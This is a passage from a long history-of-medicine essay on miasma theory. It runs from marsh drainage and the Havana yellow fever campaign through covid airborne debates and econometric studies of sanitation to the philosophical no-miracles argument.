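Giovanni Maria Lancisi, physician to Pope Clement XI, knew that marsh fevers disappeared after drainage. In *De noxiis paludum effluviis, eorumque remediis* (1717), he inferred that marshes gave off a poison. He planned a drainage scheme and mapped part of the country south-east of Rome, marking the directions of the main winds. According to *Understanding the mode of transmission of malaria agents* (2023), he thought the poison consisted of tiny animals and that marsh insects passed it on. This was close to the truth, but drainage removed the vapours, the tiny animals and the insects all at once, so he could not tell from its success which of them caused the fevers.

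Lancisi also believed that a forest south of Rome had shielded the surrounding country from marsh air, and that felling it had let the fevers in. *Dr. Macculloch on the Propagation of Malaria*, a review from the 1820s, discusses a similar report about another wood. The reviewer thought that, if the report was true, the papal government had found the remedy it had long sought in vain through drainage. The theory of vapours supports planting trees and digging ditches equally well, but planting trees leaves the marsh's pools in place.

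Engineers who knew only about vapours also could not tell whether to let sea water into a marsh or keep it out. *The Roman fever* (2016) describes ancient Ravenna, which had many mosquitoes but apparently no malaria. The Roman architect Vitruvius thought this was because the sea flooded the town's marshes during storms and stopped marsh creatures from breeding. Georgini, in *M. Georgini on Remedying the Insalubrity of Marshes* (1826), discussed the opposite belief, that marshes near Lucca were deadlier because sea water mixed with the fresh. Both men may have been describing something real, because some malaria mosquitoes breed well in brackish water and others do not.

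Drainage had mixed results. *How human practices have affected vector-borne diseases in the past* (2007) reports that fevers fell quickly after eighteenth-century drainage around Pisa and Lucca. In the valley of the Leysse, in the French Alps, a network of channels made fevers worse. The river kept flooding and wrecked the network, and mosquitoes bred in the neglected channels. Around 1830 half the people in the parish were ill. Malaria disappeared only after engineers embanked the river and drained the plain properly, between 1850 and 1870.

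The Pontine Marshes, which Vitruvius had thought pestilential, provide something closer to an experiment. Mussolini's government pumped them nearly dry in the 1930s. *While Man Deliberates, Malaria Rules* (2025) describes how German troops flooded them again during the Second World War, after which malaria rose. Engineers restored the drainage within a few years, and the insecticide DDT helped end the disease there in the 1950s. The flooding probably caused much of the wartime rise, but quinine was also scarce and infected soldiers were coming home from the Balkans.

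It is hard to say how much drainage reduced malaria in Europe. *Evidence and strategies for malaria prevention and control* (2018) concludes that it almost certainly helped, but perhaps less than people often claim. Drained land also grew food, and better-fed people resist disease better. A British analysis of the years 1840 to 1910, cited in *Malaria in Europe* (2021), linked more cattle farming and less wetland to a fall of about 20% in malaria. Malaria had almost disappeared from Britain by 1910, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

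### Cleaning Havana

American troops occupied Havana in December 1898. The city had suffered from yellow fever continuously since 1762, and Americans believed that many of their own epidemics started there. William Gorgas, an army doctor who became Havana's chief sanitary officer, had survived the disease and was immune. Gorgas (1915) recalls in *Sanitation in Panama* that doctors regarded yellow fever as the perfect example of a filth disease. The army cleaned streets and private houses and isolated the sick. Gorgas believed that no city had ever been cleaner.

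Yellow fever killed 103 people in Havana in 1899 and 310 in 1900. The cleanest districts suffered most, as the Cubans pointed out to Gorgas.

The cleaning did not cause the epidemic. One attack of yellow fever gives lifelong immunity, and most people who had grown up in Havana were immune. The city had little yellow fever in early 1899 because few people there could still catch it, and the army could easily have mistaken this for the success of its cleaning. Pierce and Writer, in *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever* (2001), report that more than 12,000 immigrants, mostly from Spain, landed between August and December 1899. Many Americans had also come to the city. Few of these newcomers had been exposed to the disease before.

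But the cleaning did not stop the epidemic either. *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever in cities, breeds in small containers of fairly clean water close to people. Most of Havana had no piped water, so households stored rain in cisterns and barrels. Gorgas's inspectors later found larvae in drinking-water jars, in flowerpots, and in the cans of water that people put under table legs to keep ants off, all of which could be found in a spotless house. Dirt did matter somewhat, since the inspectors also found mosquito larvae in cesspools, but the army missed most of the problem because it swept the streets and left the water jars alone.

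### Soiled sheets and mosquito bites

Germ theory had not yet helped. The Italian bacteriologist Giuseppe Sanarelli announced in 1897 that he had found the bacillus of yellow fever, and in 1899 a US government commission agreed and added that people breathed the bacillus in. Gorgas describes a soldier who he was sure had a different illness. The commission found the bacillus in the man and concluded that he must have had yellow fever. Diagnosing cases this way made the commission almost certain to find the bacillus in them. Army doctors then showed that Sanarelli's bacillus was the bacillus of hog cholera.

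Carlos Finlay, a Havana physician, had blamed mosquitoes for yellow fever since 1881. Gorgas argued with him almost daily for more than a year, citing past outbreaks that mosquitoes did not seem to explain, and Finlay ingeniously adjusted the theory to fit each one. Defenders of miasma had adjusted their theory in the same way, but Finlay was right that mosquitoes spread the disease. His experiments had failed because he let mosquitoes bite volunteers within a few days of biting a patient, and a mosquito cannot pass on the disease until about twelve days after that first bite.

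In November 1900 an army board under Walter Reed opened an experimental camp outside the city. *Recent Researches Concerning the Etiology, Propagation, and Prevention of Yellow Fever* (Reed, 1902) describes a small wooden house there with hardly any ventilation, heated by day and screened against mosquitoes. Seven men who had never had yellow fever took turns sleeping in it, two or three at a time, in bedding soiled with patients' vomit, urine and faeces. Some wore the patients' nightshirts. One box of bedding stank so badly that the men who opened it fled the house, but they returned to sleep there that night. None of the seven fell ill in 63 nights. Reed wanted to test the common belief that bedding carried the disease, but the foul air in the house also made the experiment a strong test of miasma theory.

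A second house was clean and airy, and a wire screen divided it in two. On 21 December the board released fifteen mosquitoes on one side of the screen, all of which had already bitten yellow fever patients. John Moran, a volunteer, entered that side three times over two days, for 70 minutes in total, and let them bite him. He fell ill on Christmas morning. Two men slept on the other side of the screen for eighteen nights, breathing the same air, and stayed well.

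Reed's final counts, which include Moran and some blood injections given after the camp had closed, were:

| Exposure | Volunteers | Yellow fever |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled bedding, no mosquitoes | 7 | 0 |
| Bites of infected mosquitoes | 12 | 10 |
| Injection of a patient's untreated blood | 7 | 6 |

The groups were small, but if bedding and bites had been equally dangerous, chance would have produced such a lopsided result only about once in 1,400 trials. The board later had mosquitoes bite two of the seven men in the first group, and both fell ill, so the group had not simply been immune.

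Reed concluded that disinfecting clothes and bedding was unnecessary. A medical journal objected in a 1901 editorial, which Pierce and Writer reprint, that this went a little too far. The first house had kept mosquitoes out, so the experiment could not show whether a mosquito might pick up the infection from a soiled sheet and then bite someone. The objection was fair, and Gorgas kept disinfecting bedding until August 1901, partly to avoid blame if the fever returned. The disease still died out after he stopped.

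Havana's doctors also used the correct theory to justify deliberately infecting people, some of whom died. They hoped a controlled bite would give newcomers a mild attack and leave them immune, and Gorgas looked forward to immunising two hundred a month. Reed's volunteers had all recovered, although Jesse Lazear, a member of the board, had died after a bite. John Guitéras, another Havana physician, tried the method on 17 people, using mosquitoes that had fed on definite cases. Eight fell ill and three died.

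### The campaign of 1901

In February 1901 Gorgas began a campaign against mosquitoes. Carpenters covered the city's water barrels, leaving a hole in each cover for rain and putting wire netting over it. Other men poured oil on puddles to suffocate the larvae when they came up to breathe. Gorgas fined householders five dollars if they had larvae on their premises, but cancelled the fine if they got rid of them. In nine months he issued about 2,500 fines and collected 50. When someone caught yellow fever, his men screened the patient's room and fumigated the neighbouring houses.

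These are Gorgas's figures for deaths in the city:

| Year | Measures | Yellow fever, January to June | Yellow fever, July to December | Malaria, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Cleaning | 5 | 98 | 909 |
| 1900 | Cleaning | 31 | 279 | 325 |
| 1901 | Cleaning, and mosquito control from February | 13 | 5 | 151 |

In June 1901 Reed wrote to Gorgas to ask whether the results had been just as encouraging at the same season in 1899. He feared that their enthusiasm might lead them to credit the campaign with an effect of the weather or some unknown cause. Gorgas replied that Havana had had hardly any susceptible people in early 1899 and now had thousands, but he agreed that they would know more by December. The campaign's effect became clear that autumn, when travellers from a nearby town repeatedly brought the disease back but it did not spread. The last case began on 26 September.

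Besides controlling mosquitoes, the authorities began recording susceptible visitors at every entrance to the city and sending inspectors to check on them three and six days later, according to the James Lind Library. The fall in deaths therefore shows that the programme as a whole worked. Reed's experiments are the main reason to think that killing mosquitoes was the part that mattered.

The malaria figures need more caution, because most of the fall came before anyone was fighting mosquitoes. Malaria killed 1,907 people in 1898, at the end of a war that had brought hunger and crowding, and by 1900 deaths were almost back to their pre-war level. But they kept falling, to four in 1912, compared with a pre-1901 low of 101 in Gorgas's table, in 1885.

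Miasma theory supported both draining marshes and sweeping streets, because both remove bad smells. Draining a marsh also removes the water in which mosquitoes breed, but sweeping a street does not affect the mosquitoes in the kitchen. The army could not have predicted from the theory that sweeping would fail. The theory had the same limitation in the Leysse valley, where preventing malaria required knowing that a blocked ditch is as dangerous as a marsh.

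### Chapin and the fear of air

By 1910 investigators had ruled out air as the cause of cholera, childbed fever, malaria and yellow fever. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, thought it caused almost no other diseases either. In *The Sources and Modes of Infection*, published that year, he argued that infections pass by close contact, including contact with the droplets that people cough out. *How did we get here* (2021) reports that the book became a popular guide for health officials and remained influential for decades. A new hospital in Providence had used his methods successfully, which added to his authority.

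Chapin thought there was little evidence for infection through the air, and he feared that worrying about air would distract people from the precautions that mattered. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, attribute this fear partly to the lingering belief in miasma, which made it harder for him to persuade people that contact was dangerous. His fear was reasonable, since a nurse who trusts an open window may well neglect to wash her hands, but it was not evidence against airborne infection.

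The evidence for contact was also weaker than it looked. People mostly catch respiratory infections from someone close by, but this would be true whether the germs travelled in large droplets that soon fall to the ground or floated in fine particles, which are thickest near the patient's mouth, like smoke near a cigarette. To tell the two routes apart, researchers need to study people who share a patient's air but never come near the patient.

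Richard Riley and his colleagues in Baltimore tested whether tuberculosis, which doctors had believed to spread in droplets, could spread through the air. They piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients into a room full of guinea pigs, and by 1962 they had shown that the animals caught the disease. Guinea pigs stayed healthy if the air they breathed had passed under ultraviolet light, which kills the bacteria. Much of the evidence that measles spreads through the air came from outbreaks in schools and doctors' surgeries, where some children caught it from a child in another room or from one who had already left the building.

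Jimenez and colleagues point out that before covid-19, doctors widely accepted only a few diseases as airborne, those that had clearly infected people in other rooms. Such infections are good proof of airborne spread, but a disease can travel through the air and still rarely reach the next room.

### Covid-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that covid-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called it misinformation to say otherwise. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the WHO began to promote ventilation that November, acknowledged in April 2021 that infectious aerosols were important, and in December 2021 called the virus airborne on one page of its website. The CDC posted a statement accepting airborne spread in September 2020 and took it down three days later. In May 2021 it accepted that inhalation was important.

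Jimenez and colleagues blame this delay partly on Chapin's legacy. In their account, generations of officials had learned to assume that respiratory infections spread in droplets, so they resisted strong evidence of airborne spread. As a result, people spent time and money disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, which do little against an airborne virus, when they could have been improving ventilation and wearing better masks.

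The paper documents the delay well, but its claim that a book from 1910 helped cause the delay is harder to show. Officials had other reasons to hesitate. Respirators were scarce, and protecting hospital staff and ventilating buildings properly would have been expensive. Jimenez and colleagues mention these explanations and consider them compatible with their own. Several of the researchers were hardly neutral, since they had argued publicly in 2020 that the virus was airborne.

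Many infection-control specialists defended the droplet theory at the time by pointing out that covid-19 spread much less readily than measles, and that hospital staff in ordinary surgical masks seemed to catch it from patients fairly rarely. These were reasonable grounds in early 2020 for doubting that the virus was airborne, but not for flatly denying it. The comparison with measles is also weak evidence, because tuberculosis spreads through the air too and is far less contagious than measles.

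In April 2024 the WHO published new terminology that it had agreed with the CDC and other health agencies. It dropped the old division between droplets and aerosols, and described infectious particles of many sizes that people can inhale at short or long range. This did more to settle the argument over the word "airborne" than the one over precautions, because the agencies did not agree on what hospitals should do for each disease.

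### Kennedy's miasma

The word "miasma" returned to the news in 2025 because of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. In a 2021 book, he had praised miasma theory and complained about the dominance of germ theory. He wrote that miasma theory emphasises "fortifying the immune system" through nutrition and reducing exposure to toxins and stress.

Historians disputed Kennedy's definition of miasma theory. Nancy Tomes, who has written a history of germ theory, rejected it outright in WSIU's *Ancient miasma theory may help explain Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s vaccine moves* (2025). Melanie Kiechle, writing for Nursing Clio, noted that someone who believed in miasma would worry about the air, but Kennedy does not advocate face masks and says nothing about ventilation. His interest in diet and constitution has more in common with humoral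 medicine.

Gregg Girvan, a think-tank fellow also quoted by WSIU, saw some truth in the arguments for both drugs and healthier habits. He is right, and his view is compatible with germ theory, which has never implied that hunger and stress are harmless. Nautilus' *The Dangers of Hot Air* (2025) compared Kennedy with Trofim Lysenko, whose false theory of heredity contributed to Soviet famines. The comparison is a warning about possible harm, but it isn't evidence that any has occurred.

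The argument has had some influence in government. Wu (2025), in *RFK Jr.'s Miasma Theory of Health Is Spreading*, reported that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, was taking up the idea that a healthy immune system can protect against even pandemic germs. Kennedy was still in office in late November 2026, when Newsday's *Fire RFK Jr., protect Americans' health* (2026) called for his dismissal.

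Reed's experiments are also relevant to that idea. He described the first volunteers to fall ill at his camp as young men in good physical condition, living in excellent hygienic surroundings. Their good health had not stopped them from catching yellow fever, though he thought that putting them to bed at once might have helped them recover.

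## How many deaths sanitation prevented: estimates from 1976 to 2025

The idea that good food protects people against infection has had more careful defenders than Kennedy. The best known is Thomas McKeown, a British physician who argued in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976) that better diets did more than drains and clean water to reduce deaths in Victorian England. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales rose from about 41 years in the early 1840s to about 53 just before the First World War. Sanitary reformers have usually received much of the credit for this increase, but they deserve less if McKeown was right.

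### Food or drains

McKeown considered five explanations for the fall in mortality, which Harris and Hinde describe in *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales* (2018): germs became less dangerous, people became more resistant to them, medicine improved, sanitation improved, or people ate and lived better. He sorted the fall between about 1850 and 1901 by how the diseases spread. Airborne diseases accounted for 44% of it, diseases carried by water and food for 33%, and everything else for 23%. McKeown assumed that sanitation could have prevented deaths only from diseases carried by water and food. He thought that deaths from airborne diseases depended mostly on nutrition, so he gave diet the largest share of the credit.

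This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as McKeown's reasons for rejecting the other explanations. It also assumes that deaths can be cleanly separated by how the disease spread. A child weakened by repeated diarrhoea may die of pneumonia, which counts as an airborne disease even if clean water would have saved the child. Even on McKeown's figures, sanitation could have caused up to a third of the fall in deaths.

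The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that the timing favoured sanitation. Local authorities sought £11 million in government-approved loans for public works between 1858 and 1870, and £84 million between 1871 and 1897. National mortality began to fall noticeably in the 1870s. This timing suggests that sanitation helped, but food was also getting cheaper in those years, and Harris and Hinde point out that many of the loans had little to do with health. National totals cannot separate the effects of sanitation and diet, so later researchers compared towns that built a lot with towns that built little.

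### English towns and their debts

Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancies in the 1860s. By the 1890s, people in Hull were living three years longer, and Hull had spent about twice as much per head on public works. Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, looked for the same pattern in about 400 districts. He measured investment by each town's outstanding loans and compared each district with itself across decades, after subtracting the changes common to all districts. He estimated that public works explained 22 to 25% of the fall in mortality.

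Chapman suspected this estimate was too low because the unhealthiest towns had the most reason to build sewers, which would make sewers look less effective than they were. To correct for this, he used each town's investment in one decade to predict its investment in the next, and estimated the effect of the predicted amount. The share explained then rose to between 54 and 60%.

The correction could still credit sewers for deaths prevented by better inspection. A town with a capable council would probably borrow in both decades, and might also inspect its housing and milk better in both. Chapman found no clear link between investment and deaths in childbirth or from violence. That makes it less likely that he was simply measuring good government, though milk inspection would not have prevented those deaths either.

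Debt is also an imperfect measure of sanitation, because a council that repays a loan still has the sewer, and towns borrowed for gasworks and trams as well. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) instead adds up what towns had spent on building waterworks and sewers, and matches it to deaths within the towns' actual boundaries. These data existed only for the 16 largest towns outside London. Five of those had private water companies throughout, so the main estimates use the other 11.

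Aidt and colleagues found that spending on sewers could explain about 13% of the fall in the death rate between 1880 and 1909. Including spending on water supply raised this to 17%, but the separate effect of water was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sewers seemed to work better in towns that had invested more in water, which makes sense because flush toilets need a good water supply.

The 13% estimate is open to doubt because Aidt and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases sewers should mainly prevent. Their records of these diseases may have been too poor to show an effect, or something else the towns did while building sewers may have saved lives.

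Aidt and colleagues also tried to reproduce Chapman's result. They applied his measure of debt to their 16 towns and found no clear effect between 1871 and 1900. When they included the 1860s, debt explained 35% of the fall. The figures for that decade are doubtful because the debt records start in 1867, but the difference suggested that early spending might have mattered most.

To check, they examined Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford, where records of loans for water go back further. Investment in water could explain about 39% of the fall in infant mortality there between 1845 and 1884. It had no visible effect on life expectancy at age 15, and its effect on infants had largely disappeared by the mid-1880s.

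Four towns is a small sample. Aidt and colleagues suggest that the first clean water might have saved the most lives because the deadliest intestinal infections depend most on water to spread. In the outbreaks they cite, the older type of cholera killed about 16% of patients and spread through water 83% of the time. Salmonella infections other than typhoid killed fewer than one patient in a thousand and hardly ever spread through water. But cholera and typhoid killed many adults, so this explanation fits badly with a benefit that appeared only in young children.

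But in a wider comparison than the four-town one, Harris and Hinde, who collected the loan records, found no obvious link between the loans and mortality. Death rates fell in the countryside too, where hardly anyone was laying sewers.

### American filters after 1900

American cities kept better records than English ones, and many installed new waterworks within a few decades of each other. In a 2005 paper, the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller examined mortality in 13 of these cities from 1900 to 1936. The cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could compare their changes in mortality, much as Snow had done in South London. They concluded that clean water was responsible for 43% of the fall in total mortality, and other researchers cited this figure widely.

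Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, extended the study to 25 cities and the years up to 1940, and also examined sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. Infant mortality fell by 11 to 12% in cities that began filtering their water, but none of the other measures had a detectable effect. In a summary of their work, *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, they also report large falls in typhoid deaths after filtration, and a 14% fall in deaths from diarrhoea and related illness.

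These percentages measure something different from Cutler and Miller's 43%, which is a share of the total decline. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, quote figures showing that infant mortality in the 13 cities fell by 62% between 1900 and 1936. A 12% reduction from filtration would leave most of that fall unexplained.

Anderson and colleagues also checked the 2005 study's data and found that 79 of its 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Cutler and Miller accepted this in their *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020). With the errors corrected, their estimate of how much filtration reduced infant mortality fell from about 35% to about 12%, almost the same as Anderson and colleagues' estimate from their larger sample.

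The two sides still disagree about total mortality. Cutler and Miller now attribute 38% of the fall to clean water, which they consider close to their original figure. Anderson and colleagues argue that filtration had only half the effect the 2005 study estimated.

Much of this disagreement is about how many people lived in each city between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates published by the Census Bureau, which had assumed that each city was still growing as fast as it had between 1900 and 1910. For later years, they estimated the population from the censuses before and after, as Anderson and colleagues did for every year.

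A small change of this kind can greatly alter a death rate. In an invented example, a city grows from 300,000 people in 1900 to 500,000 in 1910 and 600,000 in 1920. The Bureau's method gives a 1917 population of 640,000, and the other method gives 570,000. If 9,000 people died that year, the death rate was 14.1 per 1,000 by the first method and 15.8 by the second. The first rate is 11% lower, a difference about as large as the effect the two sides are trying to measure.

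Cutler and Miller call the choice debatable because neither method captures sudden changes such as the First World War or the 1918 influenza. They are right about that, but in 1917 the Bureau was guessing what the 1920 census would show, and switching methods partway through can make mortality appear to change when it didn't. Anderson and colleagues have the stronger argument, so 38% is probably too high.

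The two sides also used different dates for some filters. Philadelphia opened its filters in stages between 1902 and 1909. Anderson and colleagues dated the change to 1906, and Cutler and Miller to 1908. The different dates mattered less. When Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates, every result for total mortality fell within the margin of error of their own estimate.

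The effect of clean water also varied between groups and seasons. In a related study, Anderson, Charles, Rees and Wang found that chlorine reduced mortality among Black infants by 9% but had no observable effect among white infants. They suggest that Black families were less able to boil their water, or that their children were more vulnerable because they were less well nourished. Water filters reduced young children's deaths from diarrhoea by 15% in the cooler months but had little effect from June to September, when most of these deaths occurred. Contaminated food or contact with other people probably caused the summer cases.

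Anderson and colleagues suggest that better living conditions and nutrition caused most of the decline if clean water did not, but they call this an "educated guess". Like McKeown, they arrived at nutrition mainly by finding that other explanations accounted for too little of the decline.

### The stench of Boston

Anderson and colleagues found no benefit from treating sewage, but treatment plants mostly protect people downstream. Alsan and Goldin instead studied the sewers that carried excrement away from towns around Boston. They compared 60 Massachusetts towns and cities between 1880 and 1920. Some received new sewers, some received protected water from distant reservoirs, and some received both.

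The order in which towns joined the system depended mostly on engineering. Towns near the harbour were easier to connect, and quicksand and boulders delayed some of the lines. A town that got its sewer late through bad luck can therefore be fairly compared with one that got it early. If the healthiest or best-run towns had always gone first, their advantages could have been mistaken for the effect of the sewers.

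Sewers or clean water alone made little difference, but together they reduced mortality among children under five by about 23%. This was a third of the decline over the period on a logarithmic scale, which economists use because successive percentage falls do not simply add up. For infants, the share of the decline was 48%. Deaths among older children and adults did not change, nor did deaths from tuberculosis. This is as expected if the pipes were preventing intestinal infections, and is evidence against the idea that mortality fell just because the connected towns were becoming richer.

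In the 1870s wealthy Bostonians complained about the stench in some of the city's finest streets, and a medical journal wrote that it often caused "much sickness". A commission of engineers and doctors then recommended a sewer system for the whole area. By the time most of the surrounding towns joined it in the 1890s, the state was testing water for bacteria. At Lawrence, a mill town on a badly polluted river, a sand filter reduced the bacteria count from 10,800 per cubic centimetre to 110. Sewers and clean water were both needed, as neither did much without the other, so nobody can say how many of the children saved owed their lives to miasma theory, which had prompted the sewers, and how many to germ theory, which guided the choice of water.

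### Stockholm, 1866

Stockholm is a clearer case, because its waterworks opened more than twenty years before Koch identified the cholera bacterium. Knutsson (2025), in *The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality*, reports that in the 1850s four in ten children born there died before their first birthday. People drank from lakes and from more than 300 wells, and waste ran through open ditches in the streets.

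The city could not afford both waterworks and sewers, so it chose waterworks. In 1858 it began building a plant that filtered water slowly through sand, on the British model, and by 1861 some houses had filtered tap water. Manufacturers wanted water under pressure, and the city needed it for fighting fires. The city also wanted to wash its streets, because people believed that fumes from filth spread disease. Large-scale sewers did not follow until after 1875.

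A cholera epidemic began in late June 1866 and lasted four months. Officials recorded about 2,200 cases and 655 deaths. The city's physicians published a pamphlet advising people to eat and drink in moderation, keep their feet warm and dry, eat before going out in the morning, and open the windows. The pamphlet did not mention drinking water, although about a quarter of the population already had filtered water at home.

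Knutsson took 3,208 residential addresses, and the number of people at each, from the census of 1860. The waterworks' contract book showed the day each house had signed up, and parish registers gave the date and address of each death. He could then calculate a death rate for every address in every month from 1860 to 1872, and compare houses that had filtered water before the outbreak with houses that did not.

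The method is called an event study. It asks whether the gap between two groups changes around the time of an event. Suppose, using invented figures, that houses with taps normally had 10 fewer deaths a month per 100,000 residents than other houses. If they had 210 fewer in August 1866, the event study attributes 200 of those to the difference in water during the outbreak. In Knutsson's notation, slightly simplified, the death rate *M* at house *h* in month *t* is

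$$M_{ht} = \alpha_h + \lambda_t + \sum_{k=-8}^{9} \beta_k W_{h,t-k} + \varepsilon_{ht}$$

The term *α* accounts for each house's usual death rate, and *λ* for good and bad months that affected the whole city. *W* equals 1 for a house with filtered water in the month the outbreak began, and 0 otherwise. Each *β* therefore measures how far the gap between the two groups departed from normal *k* months after the outbreak began, and *ε* is chance variation. Adding the values of *β* from the first month onwards gives the total difference in deaths so far.

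In the month before the outbreak, the two groups of houses had almost identical death rates, 263.0 and 262.7 per 100,000. During the first two months of cholera, houses without filtered water had nearly twice the mortality of houses with it. The epidemic is barely visible on a graph of deaths in the houses with filtered water. After three months, these houses had accumulated 330 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents, and the difference later peaked at about 400. For comparison, an ordinary month averaged 212 deaths per 100,000.

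The gap in total deaths between houses with and without taps also lasted after the cholera ended. If the disease had mainly killed people who were about to die anyway, houses without taps would have had unusually few deaths in the following months, and the gap would have narrowed. It did not, which fits the official finding that most of the dead were adults in their prime.

Wealth, rather than taps, might have protected people in the houses with taps, and Knutsson had no good record of social class. But rich and poor often lived in the same building, and in an earlier epidemic mortality in Stockholm had risen steeply among the upper classes too. Knutsson also repeated the analysis for the same months of 1861 to 1864, when there was no cholera epidemic, and found no difference between the groups. If wealth had been the reason, it should have protected people in the houses with taps from the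 city's other diseases as well.

That test cannot rule out an advantage that mattered only during a cholera epidemic. Better-off families who stayed in the city in ordinary summers might have fled in 1866, for example, but only a very large exodus would have produced so wide a gap. Knutsson also used only 28,557 of about 52,000 deaths, because he left out poorhouses, hospitals and barracks, and many other deaths lacked a usable address. The missing people were probably poorer and at greater risk than average, so the true effect may have been larger.

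Neighbours may also have benefited. The waterworks did not charge by the gallon, so households could share their tap water at little cost. When Knutsson excluded unconnected houses on streets or blocks where more than 30% of houses had taps, the estimated effect almost doubled. This larger estimate is very imprecise, and he could not tell whether the neighbours gained from borrowed water, cleaner wells or cleaner streets, the only one of these that believers in miasma had hoped for.

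Stockholm had about 117,000 people in 1860, and about a quarter of them, or 30,000, lived in houses with filtered water. Knutsson's estimate of 330 to 400 deaths prevented per 100,000 people implies that filtered water prevented roughly 100 to 120 deaths in those houses during one epidemic. The filter mattered as well as the pipes. In 1892, Hamburg's pipes carried unfiltered water, which spread cholera to the whole city.

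### Sorting the evidence by date

Miasma theory deserves credit for a reform's success only if people carried out the reform because of that theory. The American water filters built after 1900 do not meet this standard, because germ theory had replaced miasma theory by then and engineers judged a filter by the bacteria it removed.

The English sewers of 1880 to 1909 are harder to attribute to the miasma theory. Parliament had passed the main sanitary laws by 1875, when many doctors still blamed bad air, but most of the spending came later. The 13% estimate covers only this period because usable figures for sewer spending begin in the 1870s. It also measures the effect of adding to the sewers towns already had, so it would leave out any lives already being saved by pipes laid after the Act of 1848. The lack of a result for earlier sewers therefore does not mean that they failed.

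London's move to a constant water supply, which Chadwick recommended in 1842, is another mixed case. Most houses still received water for only part of the day in 1871, but almost all had it day and night by 1910. Part-time supply was risky because empty pipes can suck in dirty groundwater and families can contaminate the water they store in cisterns. In *What are the Health Benefits of a Constant Water Supply?*, Troesken, Tynan and Yang (2021) compared districts that got constant supply at different times, largely because of haggling between companies and landlords over plumbing. They credit constant supply with about a fifth of the fall in deaths from waterborne diseases. Chadwick's recommendation was good, but London mostly acted on it after he had lost his influence and while his theory was losing support.

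The results are much less favourable to sanitation in the decades when miasma theory was strongest. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2019), in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, found that large towns, seaports and places on tidal rivers suffered most from cholera. The textile towns of Lancashire had relatively little, probably because of their fast streams and plentiful springs, and possibly because they had been slow to build sewers. Spending on drains and water did not reliably reduce cholera and could make it worse, as it did in London.

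American reformers were also building sewers to remove filth while doctors were still arguing about germs, according to *Water and Filth*, a study of typhoid control. Nobody has yet measured the effect of those early sewers across many cities. Anderson and colleagues plan to study the years before 1900, when American mortality was already falling.

| Measure | Years | Estimated result | Why people did it |
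|---|---|---|---|
| Drains and water in English towns | 1831–1866 | No reliable fall in cholera | Mostly fear of bad air |
| Water in four English towns | 1845–1884 | About 39% of the fall in infant mortality | Bad air, the needs of industry and, later, fear of polluted water |
| Filtered water in Stockholm | 1866 | 330 to 400 fewer deaths per 100,000 | Industry, fires, cleaner streets |
| Constant water supply in London | 1871–1910 | About a fifth of the fall in waterborne deaths | Mixed |
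| Sewers in large English towns | 1880–1909 | About 13% of the fall in all deaths | Mixed |
| Sewers and water around Boston | 1880–1920 | About a third of the fall in child mortality | Stench at first, then bacteria |
| Filters in American cities | 1900–1940 | Infant mortality 11 to 12% lower | Germ theory |

The share of prevented deaths that can clearly be credited to miasma theory is therefore small. The largest possible contribution is from the water supply of the four English towns, but that estimate is fragile, and the historian John Hassan has argued that the early waterworks mainly served industries that needed clean, soft water. Any total would also have to subtract the unknown number of Londoners who died because the sewers commission flushed filth into their drinking water.

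The hundred or so people who survived in Stockholm are the most secure part of the count, but miasma theory was only part of the reason they survived. The city also wanted water for factories and firefighting, so it might have built the same waterworks even if nobody had feared the smell in the streets.

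## What philosophers have made of miasma and humours, 1981 to 2025

Stockholm's waterworks would have saved the same people whatever its builders believed about smells. But people usually give a theory some credit when actions based on it succeed, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how much it deserves. Humoral medicine became an example in this debate in 1981, and miasma theory did later. Scientific realists have found miasma theory much harder to explain away.

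### The no-miracles argument

Realists' main argument is that a theory's success would be very hard to explain if the theory were not at least roughly true. If chemists were badly wrong about molecules, it would be strange for the drugs they design to keep working. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument.

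Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, sets out the realist argument: if scientific theories are approximately true, they will usually be successful; they are successful, so they are probably approximately true. This is like concluding that a patient with severe diarrhoea probably has cholera, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea. Whether that conclusion is sensible depends on how common cholera is and how often other illnesses cause severe diarrhoea.

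Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 theories are true, and that 90% of the true ones succeed but only 20% of the false ones do. Then 45 true theories and 190 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has about a one in five chance of being true. Ignoring how rare true theories are is an example of the base rate fallacy. Dyck discusses the problem this poses for the no-miracles argument in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2023).

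Laudan used history to attack the argument. He counted a theory as successful if it worked well, for instance by making largely correct predictions or leading to effective interventions in nature. By that standard, a drain that prevents typhoid is a success for the theory behind it. He listed a dozen theories that he thought had been successful even though their central terms referred to nothing real. The list included the crystalline spheres that supposedly carried the planets, the ether that supposedly carried light, and humoral medicine, but not miasma theory. Humoral medicine is a slightly awkward example, since blood, phlegm and yellow bile all exist.

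Laudan also pointed out that theories about real things can fail for a long time. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was strikingly unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. Similarly, Carlos Finlay, working in Havana, blamed the right mosquito for yellow fever for almost twenty years without being able to prove it.

### Humours as a counterexample

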